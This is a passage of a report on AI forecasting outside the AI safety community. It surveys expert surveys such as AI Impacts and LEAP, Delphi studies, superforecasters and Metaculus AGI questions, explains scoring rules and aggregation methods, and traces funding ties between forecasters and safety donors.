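# Who forecasts AI progress outside the AI safety community, and how their methods compare

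## Who forecasts AI, what they forecast, and how forecasts are scored

AI forecasting is the attempt to estimate what AI systems will be able to do and what will change as a result. A forecast may be a year given in a survey of researchers, a percentage on a website, a growth rate in a budget office's tables or a remark by a chief executive. Governments and investors use these forecasts to make decisions, and the forecast dates have moved a long way over the past five years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American policy research organisation RAND, describes a shift from mid-century towards the near term in estimates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines roughly as AI that performs most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The shift appears in expert surveys,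 prediction markets and models that extrapolate from computing power. The review contains no new data, and language models wrote most of the text under the RAND team's direction.

Many of the best-known AI forecasts come from the AI safety community, the loose network of researchers, organisations and donors who work to reduce large-scale risks from advanced AI. Economists, government offices, professional forecasters, AI companies and academic survey teams also forecast AI, for different purposes and with different methods. Their forecasts often appear to conflict with the safety community's and with one another's. Sarma and colleagues attribute much of this apparent conflict to differing definitions and targets. They add that some of the disagreement is real, since people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

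### Capability, deployment and economic effect

A forecast can concern a capability (what at least one AI system can do), deployment (how widely people use such systems), or an economic effect (how that use changes output, jobs or prices). Sarma and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction as a sequence. First a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Later, firms build it into widely used products and workflows. Later still, its effects begin to show in productivity, labour markets or national security.

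In their example, a researcher predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both could be right. Suppose that in 2030 a company has a system in its own data centre that does the work of a good accountant, lawyer or programmer. Regulators then spend years on liability, firms have to reorganise before the system saves them anything, and some clients insist on a human signature, so employment does not depart from its earlier trend until 2045. The two forecasts are about different events, so the forecasters would have no reason to argue over whose date was better.

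Lags of that length have happened before, as in American manufacturing, where sector-wide productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after its first adoption. AI may not repeat the pattern, because software spreads through the cloud almost at once, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and a sufficiently capable system might help with its own deployment. But user counts measure shallow deployment and are weak evidence of how far firms have rebuilt their work around the tool. The length of the lag therefore has to be forecast too, and people disagree about it.

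Forecasters can also define "capability" differently. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey of economists and four other groups, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) told respondents to count a capability as achieved only if an AI system could do the task as cheaply and reliably as humans do today. An expensive laboratory demonstration that fails half the time would pass the first of RAND's stages but fail this test. Two people forecasting capability can therefore give dates years apart simply because they define it differently.

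Karger and colleagues also point out that any forecast of AI's economic effects must cover both what the systems will be able to do and how widely they will spread. An economist who expects little growth from AI may doubt that the systems will be capable enough, or may expect capable systems but doubt that firms will adopt them. Readers can't tell which from the growth forecast alone.

### Medians and conditional forecasts

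Most published forecasts are medians. One person's median date is the year they think the event is as likely to come before as after. A group's median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order. Groups favour medians because a few extreme answers barely move them. If five people say 2029, 2031, 2040, 2060 and 2150, the median is 2040, while the average is 2062, mostly because of the 2150 answer. But a median doesn't show the spread. Two researchers can share a median of 2040 when one gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving by 2030 and the other gives it 30%, and that difference matters far more than the shared median to somebody who has to prepare for an early arrival.

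A conditional forecast is a forecast of one thing on the assumption that another happens. It is the standard way to separate how likely an event is from how much effect it would have. Suppose one economist gives rapid AI progress a 10% chance, and expects growth to average 5% a year if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Her overall forecast is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.3%. A second economist gives rapid progress a 50% chance, but expects growth of 2.6% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. His overall forecast is 0.5 × 2.6 + 0.5 × 2, which is also 2.3%, even though he disagrees with her about both the likelihood of rapid progress and its effect on growth. Karger and colleagues designed their survey to reveal such disagreements. They asked respondents to forecast growth, employment and inequality, first unconditionally and then under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and to estimate how likely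 each scenario was.

Conditional forecasts are also more useful for making decisions. As Sarma and colleagues observe, an official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether a given action would change the odds. But a conditional forecast need not describe cause and effect, which *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists among the field's open problems. Growth might be high in worlds with rapid AI progress partly because those worlds also have cheap credit and no war over Taiwan, which would have helped growth anyway. Conditional forecasts also can't be scored if the condition never comes true. Prediction markets have to refund the bets in that case, which is one reason they seldom offer such questions.

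### How a forecast gets a score

Scoring a forecast requires resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the event happened. Good criteria settle that without argument, but they can leave out part of what people want to know. "Will AI replace radiologists?" has no answer that everyone would accept. "Will the official count of employed radiologists in the United States for 2030 fall below 20,000?" has one, but it would miss a world in which hospitals keep every radiologist on the payroll to sign reports written by a machine. Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) involve the same trade-off. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasting platforms must narrow "reaching AGI" to something checkable, and they suspect that this makes the platforms' dates earlier than those in surveys with broader definitions, because narrow targets are easier to hit.

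Once questions resolve, forecasters can check their calibration, which is how closely the probabilities they gave match how often the events occurred. Of the events a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely, about 70% happen. The usual single-number measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 2% to an event that then happened scores (0.02 − 1)², or about 0.96, close to the worst possible score of 1. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

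| Probability given | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.9604 | 0.0004 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. If you believe the probability is *p* and report *q*, your expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which equals (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). Your report doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when *q* = *p*, so overstating or understating your confidence worsens your expected score. Statisticians call any rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

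Coefficient Giving explains in its *Request for Proposals* for AI forecasting tools that proper scores like this one combine calibration with informativeness, which means giving high probabilities to things that do occur. Suppose two out of ten events happen. A forecaster who gave all ten a 20% chance is perfectly calibrated and averages 0.16. One who gave all ten a 2% chance averages 0.19. One who gave 90% to the two that happened and 5% to the rest averages 0.004.

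A single score is weak evidence of skill, because a forecaster who gave an event a 2% chance may have been right to do so even if it happened. Judging skill takes many resolved questions, and AI questions are poorly suited to this because they tend to resolve together. If progress is faster than a forecaster expected, their low probabilities on coding, mathematics and video will all look bad at once, which is closer to one mistake than three. There is no track record for AGI forecasts, since AGI is a one-time future event with no resolved cases. Sarma and colleagues doubt that skill on short, well-specified questions carries over to forecasting AGI. They also say there is no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI researchers, who mostly lack forecasting practice, and superforecasters, who mostly lack knowledge of AI.

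### Five families of forecaster

Outside the safety community, most forecasts come from five groups. Survey teams collect dates and probabilities from AI researchers, mostly about capabilities. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the combined forecast of 2,778 researchers gave at least a 50% chance of AI building a payment processing site from scratch by 2028. Superforecasters, who are chosen for their accuracy on many past questions, and platforms such as Metaculus, where anyone can post a probability, forecast narrower questions with written resolution criteria. Economists forecast economic effects, mainly on productivity, output and jobs. Governments publish baseline projections, which give the single most likely path for use in budgets, and sets of scenarios, usually without probabilities. AI companies' leaders mostly predict capabilities, often within a few years,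 while the banks and analysts who follow the industry predict spending, revenue and productivity.

### Where the safety community begins

In this report, a safety-focused organisation is one whose stated purpose is to reduce large-scale risks from advanced AI. Examples are METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete; the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*; and AI Impacts, which studies questions about the future of AI. AI companies don't qualify, even though they employ safety teams, because their business is to build and sell AI systems.

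The line between the AI safety community and outside forecasters is less clear in practice than on paper, because the same donors, and some of the same people, turn up on both sides. The main donor is Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a running tally on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts its AI safety grants at $400 million for 2025 and an expected $1 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving also paid for the survey of economists that Karger and colleagues ran. Seven of that paper's fifteen authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting and runs a standing panel of experts on AI. According to Longterm Wiki's copy of *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting*, Open Philanthropy gave the institute about $6.3 million over three years for work to improve public policy and "reduce existential risk".

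Metaculus is a public benefit corporation whose stated mission concerns forecasting and public reasoning in general. Open Philanthropy has also given it about $11.9 million. *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)* (2024) records a grant of $2.75 million, after earlier grants of $5.5 million and $3 million and a $100,000 contract. Open Philanthropy made the 2024 grant in the hope of more accurate forecasts in areas such as AI and biosecurity. *Metaculus — Forecasting Tournaments* records a further $532,400 from Open Philanthropy's budget for risks from advanced AI, for tournaments that pit language models against people.

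Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks computing power, benchmarks and other AI trends, depends even more heavily on this donor. Its *Our Funding* page lists nine donations from Coefficient Giving that total almost $48 million, including $22.7 million in October 2026. They make up over nine-tenths of the total for donations whose amounts the page gives. Smaller amounts came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supports AI Impacts, and from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who gives heavily to work on existential risk. Yet Epoch AI describes itself as neutral on whether AI progress is good, makes no policy recommendations, and asks its partners for full editorial independence.

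Epoch AI also has financial ties to the AI industry. It has done paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, as well as for METR and the British government, and it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. This caused trouble because the contributing mathematicians learned of it only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Readers who worry about the safety funding behind Epoch AI's trend estimates have reason to worry about the industry funding too.

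The safety community has its own doubts about this spending. *Forecasting Is Way Overrated and We Should Stop Funding It*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, roughly estimates that the movement has spent about $100 million on forecasting and argues that it has little to show for it. Coefficient Giving closed its dedicated Forecasting Fund on March 30, 2026, but still makes key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. If anything, this ties the remaining money more closely to concerns about advanced AI.

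AI Impacts is a safety organisation. EA Forum's *AI Impacts (Organisation)* names Katja Grace and Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, as its founders, and Open Philanthropy's *AI Impacts — General Support* (2022) records a grant of $364,893 from the AI-risk budget. Grace is also the lead author of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, but the people who answered that survey were researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals, whatever they thought about safety.

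Funding from a safety donor doesn't seem to produce alarming forecasts. Open Philanthropy funded the survey by Karger and colleagues, and the economists in it mostly forecast growth close to past trends. Funders are more likely to influence which questions are asked, how they are worded and who is invited. Wording alone can shift a survey's median date by decades. Social ties may also matter. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI labs share social networks and incentives, which can push their errors in the same direction. Their acknowledgements thank Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, and Ajeya Cotra, who built an influential timelines model for Open Philanthropy, alongside Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic of rapid change.

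From here on, this report classifies each forecast by whose judgement or model it reports, and names its organiser and funder. The AI Impacts survey counts as a forecast by AI researchers, and the survey by Karger and colleagues as one by economists and the other groups they questioned. Cotra's model belongs with the safety community because, although its inputs are hardware prices and estimates of the brain's computing power, she used her own judgement to turn them into a date. Epoch AI's projections count as its own. Its purpose places it outside the safety community, though its funding brings it close. Metaculus is the hardest to classify, because its community forecast reports the judgement of whoever chose to take part, and Sarma and colleagues suspect that such pools lean towards particular kinds of technologist.

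## Surveys of AI researchers and standing expert panels

AI researchers are an obvious group to ask about the future of AI because they know which problems have resisted years of work and which are starting to be solved, and they often hear of results before the public does. This doesn't make them good forecasters. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, argues in the organization's *FAQ* on its survey methods that asking them is still worthwhile because governments already act on guesses about the future of AI. An official who chooses between rushing a technology and regulating it, for example, has to guess how large the benefits and harms will be. Grace would prefer trustworthy quantitative models, but where none exist, she thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people often beat the unstated guess of whoever is in charge.

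She also wants to show that, contrary to what people used to claim, some people who work in AI worry that it might cause human extinction. A survey can test this even if the respondents forecast badly, because the question is what researchers believe. Grace sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and advises readers to treat them as rough estimates.

Müller and Bostrom, two philosophers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, polled experts before the first AI Impacts survey. They wanted to know how expert opinion was distributed, since some people were warning of superintelligence within decades and others dismissed it as science fiction. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the median respondent gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Müller and Bostrom first published these results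 in 2014, yet the 50% date is close to the one that AI researchers gave AI Impacts ten years later. However, the earlier survey asked about a machine that could carry out most human professions about as well as a typical person, while AI Impacts asks about machines that outperform people at every task.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts ran its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. Its best-known question concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents have to assume that human science continues without major disruption, so their answers should not account for the possibility of a world war, for example.

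AI Impacts tries to find an email address for everyone who recently published in certain venues and invites them all to take its survey, rather than picking experts by reputation. The early rounds covered two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It wrote to around 20,000 researchers that year, and 15% took part.

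For the December 2024 round, Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 answers, a response rate of about 10%. Some came from people it had invited by mistake, and removing those answers left 1,580 to analyse. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It describes the round as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but its 2023 round was larger.

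| Round | Venues | Respondents analysed | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 6 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* is the source of the first two dates. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the fall between 2022 and 2023 as 13 years, which implies 2060 rather than 2059 for the earlier round, but the difference hardly matters here. The researchers' date moved by only two years between 2016 and 2022, then by twelve in the next fourteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

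AI Impacts also changed its sample in 2023, so part of that drop could come from asking different people. Grace reports that answers about extinction risk stayed similar after AI Impacts added the four venues, which is reassuring but concerns a separate question. The further drop of five years by December 2024 is better evidence that researchers brought their dates forward, because the venues were the same as the year before.

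AI Impacts has kept almost all its survey questions the same since 2016, and tested them by having people talk through their thinking as they answered. It sends most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents so it can ask more questions without making the survey longer. Respondents in 2023 answered each normal question 96% of the time on average when they saw it, though some readers have taken the smaller response totals as a sign that people skipped questions.

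### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent gives three numbers about a milestone, and analysts use them to estimate a full probability distribution. Half of the respondents are given three probabilities and supply the years, while the other half are given three future dates and supply the probabilities. AI Impacts uses both forms because the wording affects the answers. In the 2023 round, the median respondent who supplied years gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 years and a 90% chance within 50 years.

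The analysts then fit a smooth curve to each person's three points to estimate a probability for any year. They used a gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero and rise towards 100%, with two adjustable numbers that set the shape. Such a curve usually can't pass through all three points exactly, so the analysts chose the one with the smallest total squared error.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that a fitted gamma curve can badly misrepresent what a person believes. One respondent put a milestone at 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Squared error counts this as a miss of only ten points, although it cuts the respondent's doubt from one chance in ten to one in 5,000. The poor fits had little effect on the group's result, which changed only slightly when Adamczewski replaced the gamma with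 curves that pass through all three points.

The last step is to combine the individual curves, and the result depends heavily on the rule used. AI Impacts averages everyone's probability for each year. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%, so the 2047 date from the 2023 round was not the median researcher's own date.

If three respondents give HLMI by 2040 a 90%, 70% and 5% chance, the mean is 55%, so the group's headline date falls just before 2040. The median is 70%, which would put the headline date well before 2040 if the probabilities rise steadily. If the third respondent says 0.1% instead of 5%, the mean falls to 53% and the median stays at 70%, even though that respondent now thinks the event is about fifty times less likely.

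Some statisticians prefer the geometric mean of odds, which does respond to such a change. Each probability *p* is converted to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). The odds are multiplied together, and the cube root of the product (for three people) is converted back to a probability. The original three answers have odds of 9, 2.33 and 0.053, which combine to about 1.03, or 51%. If the doubter's answer is 0.1%, the result falls to 22%.

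| Rule | Answers of 90%, 70% and 5% | Answers of 90%, 70% and 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 55% | 53% |
| Median | 70% | 70% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 51% | 22% |

The geometric mean is preferable if the doubter has good grounds for 0.1%, but not if they are just overconfident. Adamczewski couldn't use it on the survey anyway, because in almost any year many of the fitted curves are so close to 0% or 100% that one person's near-certainty would determine the combined forecast.

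Averaging the years instead of the probabilities works even worse, because a few very late dates pull the average far upward. In 2023 the median answer for the time until a 90% chance of HLMI was 50 years, while the mean was about 457,000 years.

The median avoids this problem, and it gives the same curve whether you take the median probability for each year or the median year for each probability. With three people, the median probability for 2040 is at least 60% exactly when at least two of them give 60% or more for that year. That is also exactly when the median year for 60% is 2040 or earlier.

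In the real data, the median gives lower probabilities than the mean in the early years and higher ones later. For the early years, most respondents give very low probabilities, but a few give high ones that pull the mean up. For distant years, a minority who still give low probabilities pull it down. Adamczewski used the median in his own summary, although he had "very low" confidence that it improves on the mean. He also combined the forecasts for HLMI with those for the full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, which respondents put much later.

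With both changes, the same answers from the 2023 round put the year for a 50% chance at 2073 instead of 2047. The year for a 20% chance moves from 2031 to 2048, while the year for an 80% chance moves from 2110 to 2103. He advises reporting two points on the curve, never the midpoint alone, and showing how much individuals disagree. A quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance that all tasks or occupations would be automated by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%.

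### Who answers and who doesn't

Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts invited to the latest round didn't take part. Grace defends the 15% response rate in 2023 as normal for a survey of its kind, citing an analysis of 199 surveys by Hamilton (2003) that found a median response rate of 26% and an expected rate of around 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. Even an ordinary response rate can produce biased results if the people who answer think differently from those who don't.

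To check whether non-response had skewed its 2023 survey, AI Impacts looked up demographic details for many of the non-respondents. Women took part at about 66% of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia took part at 84% of the overall rate, and those who answered expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) earlier. This suggests that a fuller response would have brought the forecast date forward a little. But demographic checks can't detect differences in opinion between respondents and non-respondents of the same background.

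AI Impacts tries to reduce bias from people who don't reply by announcing the survey in advance, sending reminders and paying about $50. It could instead spend the same money on a random sample of 1,000 researchers, paying enough for 600 to answer. The sampling error on a percentage would then be at most about four points. That is small compared with the 26 years that Adamczewski's choices add, and the smaller survey would leave far less room for bias from people who don't reply.

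Because AI Impacts is a safety organisation, researchers who already worry about AI may be more likely to take part in its surveys. Grace thinks they probably are. Some have written to check that their colleagues received an invitation. But the invitation describes the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and response rates were similar whichever logos and affiliations it carried. Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the end, so few people can have quit because questions about extinction annoyed them.

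Her best evidence is that respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 5% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI, the same as the whole sample. Only 10.3% of all respondents said the subject had been a particular interest of theirs.

This is a good answer to the charge that worried researchers produced the 5% figure, but the median is not very sensitive. Many people answer such questions in round numbers, and Grace calculated that the 45th percentile of responses was also 5%, so opinion could shift quite a bit without moving the median. Her comparison also concerns risk, so it can't show whether safety-minded respondents made the HLMI forecast earlier. In December 2024 the median answer to the general risk question rose to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%.

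AI Impacts concedes that its sample probably has too few researchers from the frontier companies, the few firms that build the most advanced systems. These companies publish less and less at the venues from which it draws its invitations. Grace compared industry with academia in 2023, and both groups gave a median risk of at least 5%, but most industry researchers don't work at frontier companies. If the missing researchers share their chief executives' short timelines, a complete sample would give earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues mention that people who make a career in AI may be more optimistic about the field's potential than other informed people, which would bias the forecasts in the other direction. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to correct for it.

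The answers were also 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. In October 2026 the online publication Cybernews ran a newer but much smaller poll of 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers, according to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report by Playtech. Of these, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and another 19.4% within three to five.

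Cybernews defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. That is a lower bar than HLMI, so the survey's results can't be read as a drop from 2042. With 103 respondents, the 22.3% could easily be 15% or 30% among similar researchers. The survey also found that 52.4% thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% of respondents believed both this and that AGI was already here or would arrive within five years.

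### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

AI Impacts invites a new list of people to each survey, so it can show that researchers' views have changed as a group but not whether any particular person has changed their mind. The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to question a standing group. The panel's founding report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys of what experts believe about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects, and why.

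The 339 experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people from policy organisations and think tanks. Over half are economists or policy specialists, who would rarely be on a mailing list of NeurIPS authors. This mix suits questions about adoption and economic effects, which depend on firms and regulators as much as on the technology. But newspapers that treat LEAP's "median expert" as interchangeable with the median AI researcher are confusing different professions.

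The institute asks superforecasters and members of the public the same questions. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts. For example, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10%. The experts expected much less progress than the leaders of the top AI companies do.

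Panellists also explain their forecasts in writing. These explanations can show whether a low forecast for working hours comes from doubts about the technology or about employers, and outsiders can check them for mistakes.

Many LEAP questions will have answers that can be checked. The median expert expected AI to use 7% of American electricity in 2030 and 12% in 2040, and 15% of adults to use AI daily for companionship or emotional support by 2030, up from 6%. But the institute also asked panellists to judge AI's overall importance by comparing its impact by 2040 with that of earlier developments such as the internet, electricity and the Industrial Revolution. Sarma and colleagues report that the median expert placed AI level with a "technology of the century".

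This scale lets an economist and a computer scientist answer the same question without first agreeing on how much AI will add to growth. But each panellist has to decide what counts as the technology of a century. Two people could choose the same label while one imagines a steady rise in living standards and the other imagines mass unemployment. No official statistic will show in 2040 which of them was right.

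The institute ran into the same difficulty when it sought probabilities for several descriptions of AI in 2030, ranging from slow to rapid progress. No written rule could decide which description fitted best, so the institute asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would choose each one when the time came. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the founding report at first presented as the probability of rapid progress.

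The expected share of panellists who will call progress rapid is different from the probability of rapid progress. One panellist might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will call it rapid, and otherwise expect nobody to. Another might be sure that progress will be moderate but expect 23% of colleagues to exaggerate it. Both would answer 23%, although only the first thinks rapid progress is possible. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, including a user who writes as titotal, objected to confusing the two, and according to a comment under the institute's post *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected both the report and the post.

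By its eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the panel was also forecasting METR's measure of the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete, in skilled human working time. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of the longest tasks an agent would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. From a starting point of 1.5 hours, the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The groups differed much more on when an agent would manage eight-hour tasks at that success rate. The median superforecaster gave even odds by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037.

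METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results on May 8, while the survey wave was still open, so panellists who answered after that date had different information from those who answered in April. Frequent surveys detect changes of opinion sooner than a survey every year or two, but in a fast-moving field, collecting answers over even a few weeks can make those changes harder to measure.

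### Delphi studies

AI Impacts combines the three respondents' estimates of 90%, 70% and 5% arithmetically. In a Delphi study, each respondent would first give an estimate and an explanation anonymously, the organisers would circulate the explanations, and everyone could then revise. If the respondent at 5% expects an electricity shortage that the others overlooked, the others may lower their estimates. The respondent at 5% may also discover that they misread the question and raise their own. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous professor, or to abandon a position without embarrassment.

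MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative used this method in a study of AI risks published in June 2026. *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, an article in the Australian trade publication IDM, reports that 272 experts from 37 countries took part in three rounds in late 2025. They came from universities, companies, governments and civil society groups. For each of 24 kinds of risk, they gave probabilities for five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. They rated 18 of the risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. When they assumed that society adopts cost-effective countermeasures, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

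These figures look much more alarming than the 5% median for extinction or disempowerment in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, partly because "catastrophe" covers far more here. It includes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses (which a single severe hurricane can cause), or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The experts spread their probabilities over the middle of the scale as well as the top, which IDM interprets as uncertainty about how severe the harm would be, not about whether it would occur.

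Exchanging reasons makes agreement among participants weaker evidence. If 272 people agree without consulting one another, each adds some independent information. After three rounds, some of them may agree because one participant wrote a persuasive paragraph, whether or not it was correct. Participants may also drift towards the majority even when they are anonymous.

Asked to choose their top three concerns from 24 risks, 26.8% of the experts on the MIT panel chose AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% chose the concentration of power and 22.1% chose disinformation. If they had chosen at random, each risk would have drawn about 12.5%.

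## Superforecasters, forecasting platforms and prediction markets

Forecasting tournaments choose people for their past accuracy, whatever their field, while surveys and expert panels choose them for what they know about AI. Much of the case for the tournament approach comes from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent about twenty years collecting predictions from political experts and found that the average expert did little better than simple rules such as assuming no change. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency that serves American intelligence, began a tournament in which university teams predicted the answers to hundreds of questions about world events. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. After each year they called the top 2% "superforecasters" and put them in teams together.

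Most superforecasters stayed near the top the following year, which matters because the leaders of any large contest owe some of their rank to luck. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues also found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days in advance as regular forecasters could 60 days in advance.

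Pooling forecasts improves accuracy further. Suppose one forecaster gives an event 60%, another gives it 80%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. The average of their forecasts, 70%, scores 0.09. The Brier score of an averaged forecast equals the average of the individual scores minus the variance of the forecasts. Pooling therefore helps most when forecasters disagree, and barely helps when they all make the same mistake. The pooled forecast can still score worse than the best individual, who scored 0.04 here.

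Most tournament questions resolved within about a year, and a good record on geopolitics hasn't carried over well to AI so far. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters and the general public underestimated the past 18 months of AI progress more than AI experts did.

### Metaculus and its AGI date

Metaculus forecasters can revise their answers at any time. They give a probability for a yes-or-no question and a probability distribution for a date. Metaculus combines the yes-or-no forecasts by taking their median and the numerical ones by averaging the distributions. Its published Community Prediction also gives recent forecasts more weight, which matters for questions that stay open for years. AI Impacts uses essentially the same averaging method, so the way forecasts are combined can't explain much of the gap between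 Metaculus's AGI date and the researchers' date.

Metaculus scores forecasters against one another. On a yes-or-no question, your score against another forecaster is 100 × ln(p/q), where p is the probability you gave to the actual outcome and q is the probability they gave it. If you gave 80% to an event that happened and I gave it 60%, you score about 29 and I score about −29. Like the Brier score, this rule rewards honest reporting, but it punishes confident errors much more. Somebody who gave 1% to an event that happened would score about −391 against a rival who gave it 50%.

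The best-known Metaculus question on AI opened in August 2020. It asks when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", and a single system must meet four conditions:

- It reliably passes a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to catch it out and can send text, images and audio.
- It can control a robot well enough to assemble a complicated model car from written instructions.
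- It answers at least 75% of questions correctly in every subject of a large academic test, and 90% on average.
- It solves 90% of interview-level problems in a set of programming exercises on its first attempt.

Metaculus has an easier companion question on "weakly general" AI. For it to resolve, somebody must demonstrate a system that meets the criteria, or the system's developers must credibly state that it could. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts he selects vote on it. The official date is the day somebody first described the system in public, even if the vote comes much later.

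The forecast for the harder question has moved both ways:

| When | Median date | Middle half of the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2070 | |
| Early 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
| Late October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 |
| March 15, 2026 | September 2032 | |

The first figure comes from *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that encourages people to work on risks from AI. The second comes from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), and the third from the page of the companion question, by the user Anthony (2020). The last, from Longterm Wiki's copy of the question, is the most recent dated figure.

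Sarma and colleagues write that Metaculus dates have shifted from 50 years away to five. That was true at the low point in early 2025, but forecasters then pushed the median date back by about three years, and in March 2026 it was six and a half years away. They did so while AI was progressing quickly on software tasks, so the change may partly reflect doubts about robots. A system that can do remote office work but can't build the model car doesn't count. 80,000 Hours considers the definition too loose in another respect, because a system could meet all four conditions without being able to manage a long project or have a new scientific idea. The Metaculus date is therefore a poor guide to when AI could automate research or office work, which might come earlier or later.

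Forecasters also have little to gain from working hard on this question. They may wait decades for a score, and if they expect AGI to change everything, they may not care about their Metaculus ranking once it arrives.

### Panels of selected forecasters

Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the tournament team, sells forecasts by superforecasters to governments, charities and businesses. Clients supply many of the questions, and the forecasters discuss them in teams and update their answers as events unfold. Samotsvety is a much smaller group of forecasters with outstanding tournament records, several of whom have spent years thinking about AI.

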